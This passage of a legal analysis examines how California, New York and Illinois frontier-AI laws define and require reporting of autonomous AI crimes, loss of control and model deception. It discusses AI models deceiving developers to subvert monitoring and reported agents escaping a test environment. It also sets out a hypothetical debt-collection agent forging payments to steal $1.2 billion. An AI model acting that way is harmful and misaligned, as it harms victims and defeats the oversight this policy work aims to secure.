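| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk | See below | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

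The autonomous-conduct clause therefore affects reporting only when harm has occurred or the model has deceived its developer. Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable if even one person is injured. A developer must report an incident in which a model escapes its control and breaks someone's arm, but probably doesn't have to report an $800 million theft by an unsupervised model if nobody is hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer.

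The laws don't specify how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk counts as having materialised. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, so the natural reading is that it materialises when a loss of that size occurs. A broader reading would cover any harm from a danger that could have become that large, including an $800 million theft. The broader reading would give the state much better warning, but developers would have to guess how bad each small incident might have been.

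California's handling of one incident is consistent with a high threshold. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state decided that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Near misses mostly go unreported because no harm has materialised, as when a target's defences stop an agent's cyberattack that could have cost billions. The deception category can cover a near miss, but only if the model deceived its developer, not just a customer, and did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

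The word "foreseeable" creates another oddity. A developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen was never a catastrophic risk, so no such risk materialised and it has nothing to report. This would exempt the surprises that a government most wants to hear about. A California court would have good grounds to reject the argument, since SB 53 requires that it be construed liberally to serve its purposes, and one of its findings refers to informing authorities of "emerging risks".

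There is now pressure to widen the reporting duty. In August 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, after alarm over rogue AI incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, which are not law, include broader incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

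### Models at work inside the company

The definition includes the developer's "use" of a model, so it covers internal use before any customer has access. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, sometimes for months before release, and a model can do damage during that time.

All three laws require a large developer's framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is the closest the state laws come to a duty about autonomy, but the developer only has to describe its approach and follow it. The laws set no minimum level of supervision, so a company could let thousands of agents work unsupervised on its servers if its framework allowed this.

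The duty is also closer to the loss-of-control clause than to the autonomous-conduct clause, because a model can circumvent oversight only if oversight exists. If a company never had anyone watching its agents, the risk falls under the general duty to manage risk from internal use.

Large developers must normally send the state a summary of internal-use risk every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change. California already accepts these summaries, along with incident reports from developers and the public, through a secure portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. All three states exempt the summaries and incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily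 check what a company has disclosed.

### California, New York and Illinois compared

The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 repeats California's autonomous-conduct clause word for word, and New York's clause is also the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) accurately describes the Illinois definition as a whole as "virtually identical" to the other two.

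New York adopted this wording through an amendment to the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment, which aligned key definitions with California's, in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statute is a better source for the clause than Wiley's summary, which leaves out extortion and refers to conduct with "no human oversight", without the word "meaningful". That omission would limit the clause to cases where nobody was watching at all.

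The states differ more in their deadlines and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
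| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Missing disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
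| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | By January 2029 |

The 24-hour report goes to a suitable authority, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that handles the other reports.

When the deadline starts may matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer sees strange transfers in a customer's logs on 1 March, has good reason by 3 March to believe that its model stole the money, and confirms this on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report is due by 6 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and so had until 4 April to report it.

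Before New York amended the RAISE Act, its Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, ten times the current caps, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York and California frameworks, which the firm describes as identical, differ slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one, so a vague framework is somewhat riskier in New York.

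California's main penalty clause, like those in the other two states, names only large frontier developers.

### A theft of $1.2 billion

In a made-up case, a developer with $4 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it. A payments company uses the model to build an agent that collects overdue debts. One Friday evening, an employee tells the agent to recover everything outstanding and goes home. By Monday, the agent has sent several hundred forged payment instructions to eleven banks, without breaking any computer systems. The banks have moved $1.2 billion, most of it never owed, to the company's accounts.

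The model is well over the compute threshold, so it is a frontier model. The developer deployed it by selling access to the payments company. The deployment probably contributed materially to the loss, since the model wrote the forgeries and chose where to send them. For the same reason, the exclusion for harm involving other software doesn't apply. The other exclusions don't apply either, because the federal government wasn't involved and the loss came from the agent's actions, not from information it gave anyone.

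The $1.2 billion loss is above the $1 billion threshold, and money in a bank account is property. But the banks might recover $400 million by Wednesday, which would reduce the final loss to $800 million. The laws don't specify whether to count the loss before or after recovery. It should probably be counted before, since a stolen car is still stolen if the police find it the next day, but a developer would have a decent argument for counting it after.

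Several hundred transfers over one weekend, all from one instruction to one agent, look like a single incident. The answer would be different if 40 unrelated customers ran agents on the same model and each agent stole $30 million at some point during the year. The total would still be $1.2 billion, but each theft would be far below the threshold. The state could argue that one flaw in the model made all the thefts a single incident, but this stretches the ordinary meaning of "incident".

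A person who used forged instructions to obtain the money, knowing that nobody owed it, would commit theft by false pretense, which the clause expressly includes. The developer's best reply is that the agent treated the debts as real, since a human who honestly believed the money was owed might lack the intent for theft. The forgeries make this hard to accept. Without them, the developer would have a much stronger case, because the agent committed no obvious cyberattack that could satisfy the clause instead of theft.

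The risk also had to be foreseeable and material beforehand. If the developer's own tests had shown the model forging documents in simulated financial work, a theft like this was foreseeable, and the potential loss would be large enough to make even a modest probability material. If years of testing had shown no such behavior, the developer could dispute that the risk was either foreseeable or material.

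If the agent also had no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a catastrophic risk has materialised and the developer must report a critical safety incident. California gives it 15 days from discovery, and from 2027 New York and Illinois will give it 72 hours. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because nobody is in physical danger. The report must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so the developer would have to explain why it thinks the supervision was inadequate, even though it may know little about how the payments company worked. If it fails to report, it could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, less than a thousandth of the amount stolen.

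If the employee had meaningfully supervised the agent all weekend, the theft would fall outside the autonomous-conduct clause, even though the banks would have lost just as much. The developer would then have to report it only if the agent had evaded the control of its developer or user, or had deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

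## How the autonomous-conduct clause was drafted, from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

The autonomous-conduct clause goes back to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Over the next two years, legislators in California and New York changed the clause from covering a model that acted "autonomously" to one with "limited" and finally "no meaningful" human oversight. They also narrowed the conduct it covered from almost any crime to a cyberattack or one of four crimes. They explained few of these changes at the time.

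| Version | Human involvement | Conduct covered | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 20 March 2024 | Model acts "autonomously" | Anything criminal if a human did it | $500 million in damage |
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | "Autonomously" | Penal Code violation that injures someone, or steals or harms property | $500 million in damage |
| SB 1047, amendments of 18 June 2024 | "Autonomously" | Serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million |
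| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "No meaningful human intervention" | Crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | "Limited human intervention" | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
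| SB 53, amendments of 16 July 2025 | "Limited human intervention" | Murder and assault added | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

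### "Autonomously" in the first drafts

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than today's laws do. Developers of the largest models would have had to test them for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and keep them off the market if the danger was unreasonable. The clause would therefore have helped determine whether a company could release a model at all, whereas now it affects only what the company must assess, publish and report.

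As of 20 March 2024, SB 1047 listed several "hazardous capabilities", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). One covered damage of $500 million or more caused by a model that "autonomously engages in conduct" for which a human could be prosecuted. Any crime counted, however minor, if the damage was large enough. Deaths counted toward the threshold only if they were given a monetary value.

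*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an 18 June hearing, contains the next two versions of the clause. In the 5 June text, the conduct had to violate the Penal Code, California's main criminal statute, and either injure a person or steal or harm property. The committee's amendments changed this to a "serious or violent felony" and added mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million.

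The new crime test relied on California's lists of serious and violent felonies, which don't include ordinary theft. An agent that quietly moved $600 million out of other people's bank accounts would have met the 5 June test but probably not the amended one. The committee described such edits only as language changes to clarify the bill's scope and requirements, and it gave no sign of wanting to exclude theft, which the final text covered again.

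The committee explained two other changes better. It replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" because the bill switched between the terms and defined one by pointing to the other. It also narrowed an exemption for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without a large model. The committee warned that, with the original exemption, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The narrower exemption applied only to publicly accessible information, and all three state laws now have a version of it.

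The objections the committee quoted at this stage were about other parts of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, for instance, criticized the shutdown requirement and a rule that made developers judge a model's safety before training it.

### "Limited human oversight" in the final bill

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) in the last days of August 2024. That text replaced "autonomously" in the clause with a requirement that the model act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

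The crime test grew again, requiring that the conduct result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and that it be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Deaths caused by an unsupervised agent's gross negligence could therefore have counted, but they probably don't under the clause in today's laws.

The legislature made the change some time after the June hearing, and the reason isn't on record. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes nineteen changes but not this one. The most likely reason is that the bill never defined "autonomously", so a judge would have had to guess how much independence the word required. Under the new wording, a court can at least investigate what people were doing while the model acted.

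SB 1047 covered cyberattacks in a separate clause with no condition about oversight. The clause applied to attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, with a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" them. An attack by a hacker who typed in a model's instructions line by line would therefore have counted as a critical harm if it did enough damage.

### A model that does what nobody asked for

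SB 1047 also used "autonomously" in its duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The 5 June version added that the behaviour had to materially increase the risk of a hazardous capability being used. The committee's amendments cut those words. This made little difference because the general definition of an incident already required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm. The final text kept the category and extended it to copies and modified versions of a model.

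This category could have covered near misses that the current laws mostly leave out. For example, an agent that a company uses to tidy its files might start probing a power station's network. The developer would have had to report this even if the probing failed, provided that it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The category depended on what the user had requested, regardless of whether anyone was supervising the agent. An agent that strayed from its task under close supervision could therefore have caused a reportable incident without meeting the autonomous-conduct clause. SB 53 has no such category. Its closest equivalents are incidents involving loss of control and deception of the developer. The omission fits SB 53's narrower aims, but that explanation is an inference.

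### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, quotes much of his veto message. In the quoted passages, Newsom objects to the trigger for the whole bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. He raises no objection there to the autonomous-conduct clause.

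Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would impose strict rules on a large model even for the most basic tasks.

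The first argument is right that the clause didn't cover small models, however independently they acted. The March 2024 draft had partly filled this gap by also covering models with "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks, but that provision was gone by June. Even that draft would probably have missed a small model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold and no provision for smaller models. He may have been less concerned about the gap because SB 53 is mostly about disclosure.

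After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In its final report, published on 17 June 2025, the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessments. It advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. The group considered compute thresholds most useful as an easy first filter for finding companies that may need closer scrutiny.

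The group cited Annex XIII of the EU Act as an example of a more flexible approach. Its summary of the annex, as quoted by the committee, lists parameters, data, cost, energy use, benchmarks and market reach, but leaves out autonomy and tools. A California legislator could have read that summary without learning that the EU counts autonomy toward designation.

The group did warn that capable systems may learn to deceive people and circumvent oversight, and it wanted safeguards during companies' internal testing as well as after release. The committee used this passage to justify SB 53's disclosures about internal use. The passage supports those disclosures and the loss-of-control clause better than it supports a clause about crimes committed without supervision.

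### New York's "no meaningful human intervention"

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The bill-tracking site Open States lists amended versions dated 3 and 9 June. The Senate passed the bill on 12 June. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes argued for it in general terms, comparing AI without safety rules to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

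The clause covered a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives the same words for the bill that passed. Like SB 1047, the bill barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

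New York's drafters seem to have started from SB 1047. Their crime test repeats California's final 2024 wording almost exactly, including recklessness, gross negligence, and aiding and abetting. They kept only "intervention" from SB 1047's three nouns for human involvement, and made the adjective stricter. Their definition of critical harm had no separate clause for cyberattacks. Apart from the clause on weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack counted as critical harm only if it was a crime and no human meaningfully intervened.

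Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm summary, gives the clause as "limited human intervention". The summary also differs from the text that passed in some smaller details, such as referring to more than 100 casualties instead of 100 or more and including a developer's "creation" of a model. The firm was probably working from an earlier version, which would mean that New York tightened the clause between late March and 9 June. No reason for that change is on record.

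A commenter on the online post *RTFB the RAISE Act* noted that AI models arguably have no mental states and so can't have the intent that many crimes require. The commenter read the crime test's words "if committed by a human" as an attempt to rule out this defence. That reading is sensible, though California's June 2024 text was more explicit, because it referred to a hypothetical human "with the requisite mental state". Those words would have helped with the question of intent, which today's laws leave open, but the California Legislature dropped them in August 2024 and they have not reappeared.

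### SB 53 in July 2025

SB 53 gained most of its safety duties through amendments on 8 July 2025, though its official subject line on 16 July still mentioned only public computing, foundation models and whistleblowers. The 8 July text listed "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to commit extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony "with limited human intervention". Naming theft separately made sense because California's lists of serious and violent felonies leave out ordinary theft.

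Under a separate entry on the list, a model had a dangerous capability if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", regardless of who was directing it.

On 16 July, the committee's amendments added murder and assault, replaced theft "by deception" with theft by "false pretense", and cut the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The committee listed these edits under "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although the lower threshold was a substantive change. The phrase "serious or violent felony" disappeared either then or by 5 September. Murder is already a serious felony, so the drafters probably added it to replace the broader phrase.

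The July text would have given the clause more practical effect than it has now. Developers would have had to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of their own thresholds for a dangerous capability. For example, a company whose threshold was a successful theft in a simulated bank with little human help would have had to report the first model that managed it, even though nobody had lost any money. Violations that created a material risk of catastrophe would also have carried higher penalties, up to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation.

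The committee's explanation of the four dangerous capabilities is the closest thing on record to a reason for the clause. Following the working group's idea of marginal risk, it argued that each capability had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. It wrote that models operating with "minimal or no human prompting" could commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technology could not.

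This argument works well for hacking but less well for theft or assault, which have never required much expertise. A better argument for including theft and assault is that a model might commit them without any human criminal, and that one faulty model can run in thousands of copies.

### What opponents and supporters said

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups attacked the clause in a letter quoted at length in the committee's July analysis. They complained that the bill's dangerous capabilities included things existing software could already do, such as assisting in a cyberattack or committing a crime with "limited human intervention".

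They had a point about the wording, because ordinary ransomware could be described as committing extortion with limited human intervention. It locks a victim's files and demands payment without anyone directing it at the time. But SB 53 applied only if a developer's foundation model materially contributed to the harm, which would have excluded ordinary ransomware. The harm also had to be enormous, and very little ordinary ransomware would have met that condition.

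The trade groups also repeated Newsom's argument about small models and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with powerful models. They wanted the bill's scope to depend on risk and capability rather than the developer's size. Such a test could have made autonomy relevant to scope, as it is in the EU, although the letter didn't propose that.

Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and objected to "highly abstract" dangers such as a model evading human control. The group also criticised a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the July text didn't contain, so its letter is weaker evidence about that text.

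Supporters said little about the clause. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies argued that the bill required little of large companies beyond what they were already doing voluntarily. They described the list of reportable incidents as "tightly defined", but did not discuss how much human involvement should exclude a crime from the definition.

### The September rewrite

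The text of 5 September 2025 has the clause in its present form. It replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and added cyberattacks. The crimes were now limited to murder, assault, extortion and theft, and the bill no longer had a separate definition of "dangerous capability". The definition of catastrophic risk now referred to a model "doing" something in an incident, whereas the July version referred to what a model had the capacity to do. SB 1047 had shifted similarly from capabilities to harms in June 2024.

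The change for cyberattacks was probably the most important. Under the July text, a model that helped a hacker shut down a power grid had a dangerous capability even if the hacker directed every step. Under the September text, the same attack counts only if no human meaningfully oversees the model or if the model evades control.

For a second hearing, on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed ways the author had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including "narrowing and refining various definitions". The list doesn't mention human oversight, cyberattacks or the choice of crimes, so the record contains a general reason for the rewrite but none for these particular words.

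A comparison of the trade groups' July letter with the September text makes it likely that their objections influenced the clause:

| Objection or request in July | SB 53 on 5 September |
|---|---|
| "Limited human intervention" covers existing software | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| "Assist in a cyberattack" covers existing software | Covers only cyberattacks by a model without meaningful oversight |
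| "Scheme, or course of conduct" contradicts "single incident" | Single incident only |
| Exclude publicly available data | New exclusion for publicly accessible information |
| Exclude non-material contributions | New exclusion for harm involving other software |
| Exclude "federation operation", apparently a slip for federal operations | New exclusion for lawful federal activity |
| Exclude blackmail and theft by deception | Still covers extortion and theft by false pretense |

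Dropping "scheme, or course of conduct" also affects how much autonomous crime the definition covers. Under the July text, the state could fairly have argued for adding together many smaller thefts that resulted from the same flaw in a model.

The rewrite weakened two other parts of the bill that could have brought unsupervised agents to the state's attention. The July text made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property, but the September text required it to cause death or bodily injury. The July text protected any employee or contractor who reported a catastrophic risk. The September version protects only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents, and they must have reason to believe the risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

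Few people had time to debate the new wording, which was published late in the week before the hearing. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. It still listed Chamber of Progress as opposed, the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the author amended the bill, and Anthropic in support. The committee's explanation of the clause had also barely changed since July, when the bill required only limited human intervention. It still referred to "minimal or no human prompting".

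### Which state used "no meaningful" first

New York adopted the stricter phrase, "no meaningful", before California did. The phrase was in New York's version of 9 June 2025, which became the passed bill. California's bill still had "limited" on 16 July but had adopted "no meaningful" by 5 September.

California probably borrowed "no meaningful" from New York's RAISE Act. SB 53's September wording combined that phrase with the three nouns from California's own SB 1047. It also applied the oversight test to cyberattacks, which brought SB 53 closer to New York's bill, where a human-directed cyberattack generally didn't count either. California's legislators knew about the RAISE Act, because the committee's July analysis has a section comparing the two bills. This evidence is circumstantial, and the drafters may have arrived at a fairly natural phrase on their own.

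### New York repeals its own version

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, the date BillTrack50 gives for her approval memo. The New York Law Journal (2025) identifies the signed bill as S6953B/A6453B, the June version. New York's statute therefore originally included the phrase "no meaningful human intervention" and the broad crime test.

That version lasted about three months. According to the New York State Senate's text, the March 2026 amendment repealed all of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the signed act had added, and replaced it with a new Article 44-B that contains California's clause.

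The replacement both widened and narrowed New York's definition. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and added the loss-of-control clause. But deaths caused by an agent's recklessness or gross negligence could have met the December law's crime test and probably don't meet the new one. The two added nouns also matter, because a person who only watches a model may be overseeing it but isn't intervening.

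The reason for this change is much clearer than for the earlier ones. New York was aligning its law with California's, as the law firms Wiley and Morrison Foerster have explained. New York also borrowed a legislative finding for its new article, which says that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care, in proportion to the foreseeable risks. California's bill already included this finding in July 2025, with only small differences in wording.

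## What "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" can mean

California, New York and Illinois all use the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to separate autonomous conduct from conduct with enough human involvement, but none of their laws defines it. Testifying against the Illinois bill in May, the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) asked whether a person must review every decision or every tenth one, and whether remote monitoring would be enough.

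New York may eventually clarify the phrase through regulation, because the New York State Senate's text includes a section on rulemaking authority. California regulators are less likely to do so. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust some key definitions, but the final version dropped that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A court or the legislature will probably have to clarify the phrase there.

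A developer assessing a model before release often does not need to know exactly what the phrase means. If thousands of companies build agents on the model, some will leave their agents unsupervised under any reading of the phrase, and the developer has to plan for that. The exact meaning matters most after an incident, when the developer must decide whether to report it. NetChoice also complained that no auditor could certify "meaningful human oversight", but this point is weaker because none of the laws requires a company to have such oversight. An auditor would need to judge it only if the company had promised it in its own framework.

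### One kind of involvement is probably enough

The clause most naturally covers conduct only when meaningful oversight, meaningful intervention and meaningful supervision are all missing, just as a house with "no gas, water, or electricity" lacks all three. Each noun legislators add to the list narrows the clause, because it gives the developer another way to fall outside it.

On the opposite reading, the clause would apply if any one of oversight, intervention, or supervision were missing. It would then cover an agent whenever its supervisor saw no reason to interrupt, since nobody would have intervened. That would include most well-supervised agents, which can't be the aim.

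Summaries that shorten the list can therefore mislead. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the clause as covering criminal conduct "without meaningful human oversight", while the Future of Privacy Forum refers to conduct "without meaningful human intervention". If an operator watches an agent and understands what it is doing but never intervenes, the agent's conduct falls outside Cooley's version and the actual text, but inside the Forum's version.

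"Oversight" and "supervision" are close to synonyms. Courts try to give each word in a statute its own meaning, so a developer could argue that supervision means directing the work as it happens and that oversight means something looser, such as a manager reading weekly reports. But legislators often use several near-synonyms to be safe, and a court may not give the difference much weight.

An adjective before a list usually applies to every item, so "meaningful" describes intervention and supervision as well as oversight. Otherwise, the clause would not cover a cyberattack if a person had intervened in any trivial way, such as by plugging a laptop back in during the attack.

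### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

SB 53's earlier wording, "limited human intervention", was about the amount of human involvement, while the final wording is more about its quality. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions, and a clerk properly checks 40 of them and can stop the agent at any time. The earlier wording would probably have covered the agent's conduct, because the clerk's involvement is limited. The final wording probably doesn't cover it, because the 40 proper checks are meaningful oversight.

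Now suppose the clerk approves all 400 actions without reading any. If the clause said only "no human oversight", the approvals might take the conduct outside it. The word "meaningful" lets a court disregard them. The enacted phrase therefore covers more conduct than "no" alone would, but less than "limited" would.

California courts often treat the removal of words from a bill as evidence that the legislature didn't want what those words would have done. This would make it hard for the Attorney General to argue that the clause still covers conduct under minimal but genuine supervision. SB 53's instruction to read the act liberally helps that argument only where the text allows more than one reading.

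### What other laws count as meaningful

Most of the experience with this question comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can avoid the restriction by involving a human, much as a developer can avoid the autonomous-conduct clause by pointing to one. But under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count. To count, an employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

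The United Kingdom now has almost the same wording as the American states. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the UK's revised rules on automated decisions, in effect since 5 February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, says the reviewer should understand the system and its limits, look at the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

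The guidance on knowledge and authority fits agents well, but the rule on spot checks fits them less well. The ICO rejects ad hoc checks because some decisions will never receive one, which makes sense when each decision affects a different person. But the steps of a cyberattack depend on each other, so catching one may stop the rest. If a supervisor checks one action in ten at random, and 20 of an agent's actions look plainly wrong, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If only one action looks wrong, the chance is 10 percent. So the answer to NetChoice's question about every tenth decision may depend on how many of an agent's actions look wrong before the damage is done.

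Detailed guidance doesn't guarantee consistent practice either. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the process between them.

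The Court didn't examine how carefully bank employees looked at applications. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it relied on the German court's description, in which lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lawyer could use similar evidence about an agent whose supervisor approves 99 percent of its requests, though a high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of a good agent's requests deserve approval. The Court also wanted to protect people's right to an explanation of the decision, which the state AI laws don't include.

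A California court might look to the state's own rules for technology that replaces human decision-making. The state's privacy agency adopted them in July 2025, and businesses must comply by January 2027. The test for human involvement, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

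The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* describes the rules as focused on "a use without any human involvement". A use can fit that description even if a person approves the output, as long as they don't read it. The agency first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but changed this to "substantially replaces" in May 2025 in response to public comments. The legislature narrowed SB 53 similarly that September.

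This is probably the best available model for "meaningful" in California, although the privacy rules cover a different subject, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. They also assume that a reviewer has one output to read and time to read it, whereas an agent may produce hundreds of outputs an hour, each of which makes sense only in light of the previous ones.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals more directly with systems in operation. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to override the system's output and stop the system safely, and they must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The oversight must also suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. These requirements describe good oversight, whereas the state clause applies only when there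 is no meaningful oversight. An agent's supervisor could therefore fall short of Article 14 and still provide meaningful oversight.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The British group Article 36 promoted it from 2013, and governments then disagreed for years in United Nations talks about what it required. The group argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. That argument carries over easily to the state laws. The rest of the debate is less useful for them because it concerns which weapons governments should allow and who should answer for a killing. Participants could ask for a high standard of control without having to decide exactly where control disappears.

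### Before, during and after the conduct

The clause refers to a model "engaging in conduct" without meaningful oversight, which ties the oversight to the conduct. A developer's pre-release safety tests therefore shouldn't count as oversight, however thorough they were.

Approval at the start is harder to classify because it depends largely on what the person approved. If a manager reads a list of 300 payments, with the amounts and recipients, and the agent sends exactly those payments overnight, the manager has still reviewed the conduct. If the manager approves only the goal of collecting debts, and the agent invents the payments, nobody has reviewed them. The $1.2 billion theft in the earlier example happened this way, so the employee provided no meaningful oversight.

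It is less clear whether a supervisor must be able to stop the agent. A developer could argue that the clause lists "intervention" separately, so "oversight" must include watching without any power to act. The British and Californian tests support the opposite reading, since each requires authority to change the result. That reading also fits the word "meaningful" better, because someone who watches a theft but can't act in time isn't overseeing it in any useful sense.

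Automated monitoring alone doesn't count as meaningful human oversight, because a person must be involved. Software that freezes an agent until a person has looked at a suspicious step probably counts, at least for the steps it freezes, but software that emails a warning to an inbox nobody opens for two days doesn't.

Developers also scan how customers use their models and have staff review what the scans flag. If this review counted as human oversight of everything the models did, the clause would almost never apply. It should count only when a person saw the relevant conduct in time to intervene.

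### Whose oversight counts

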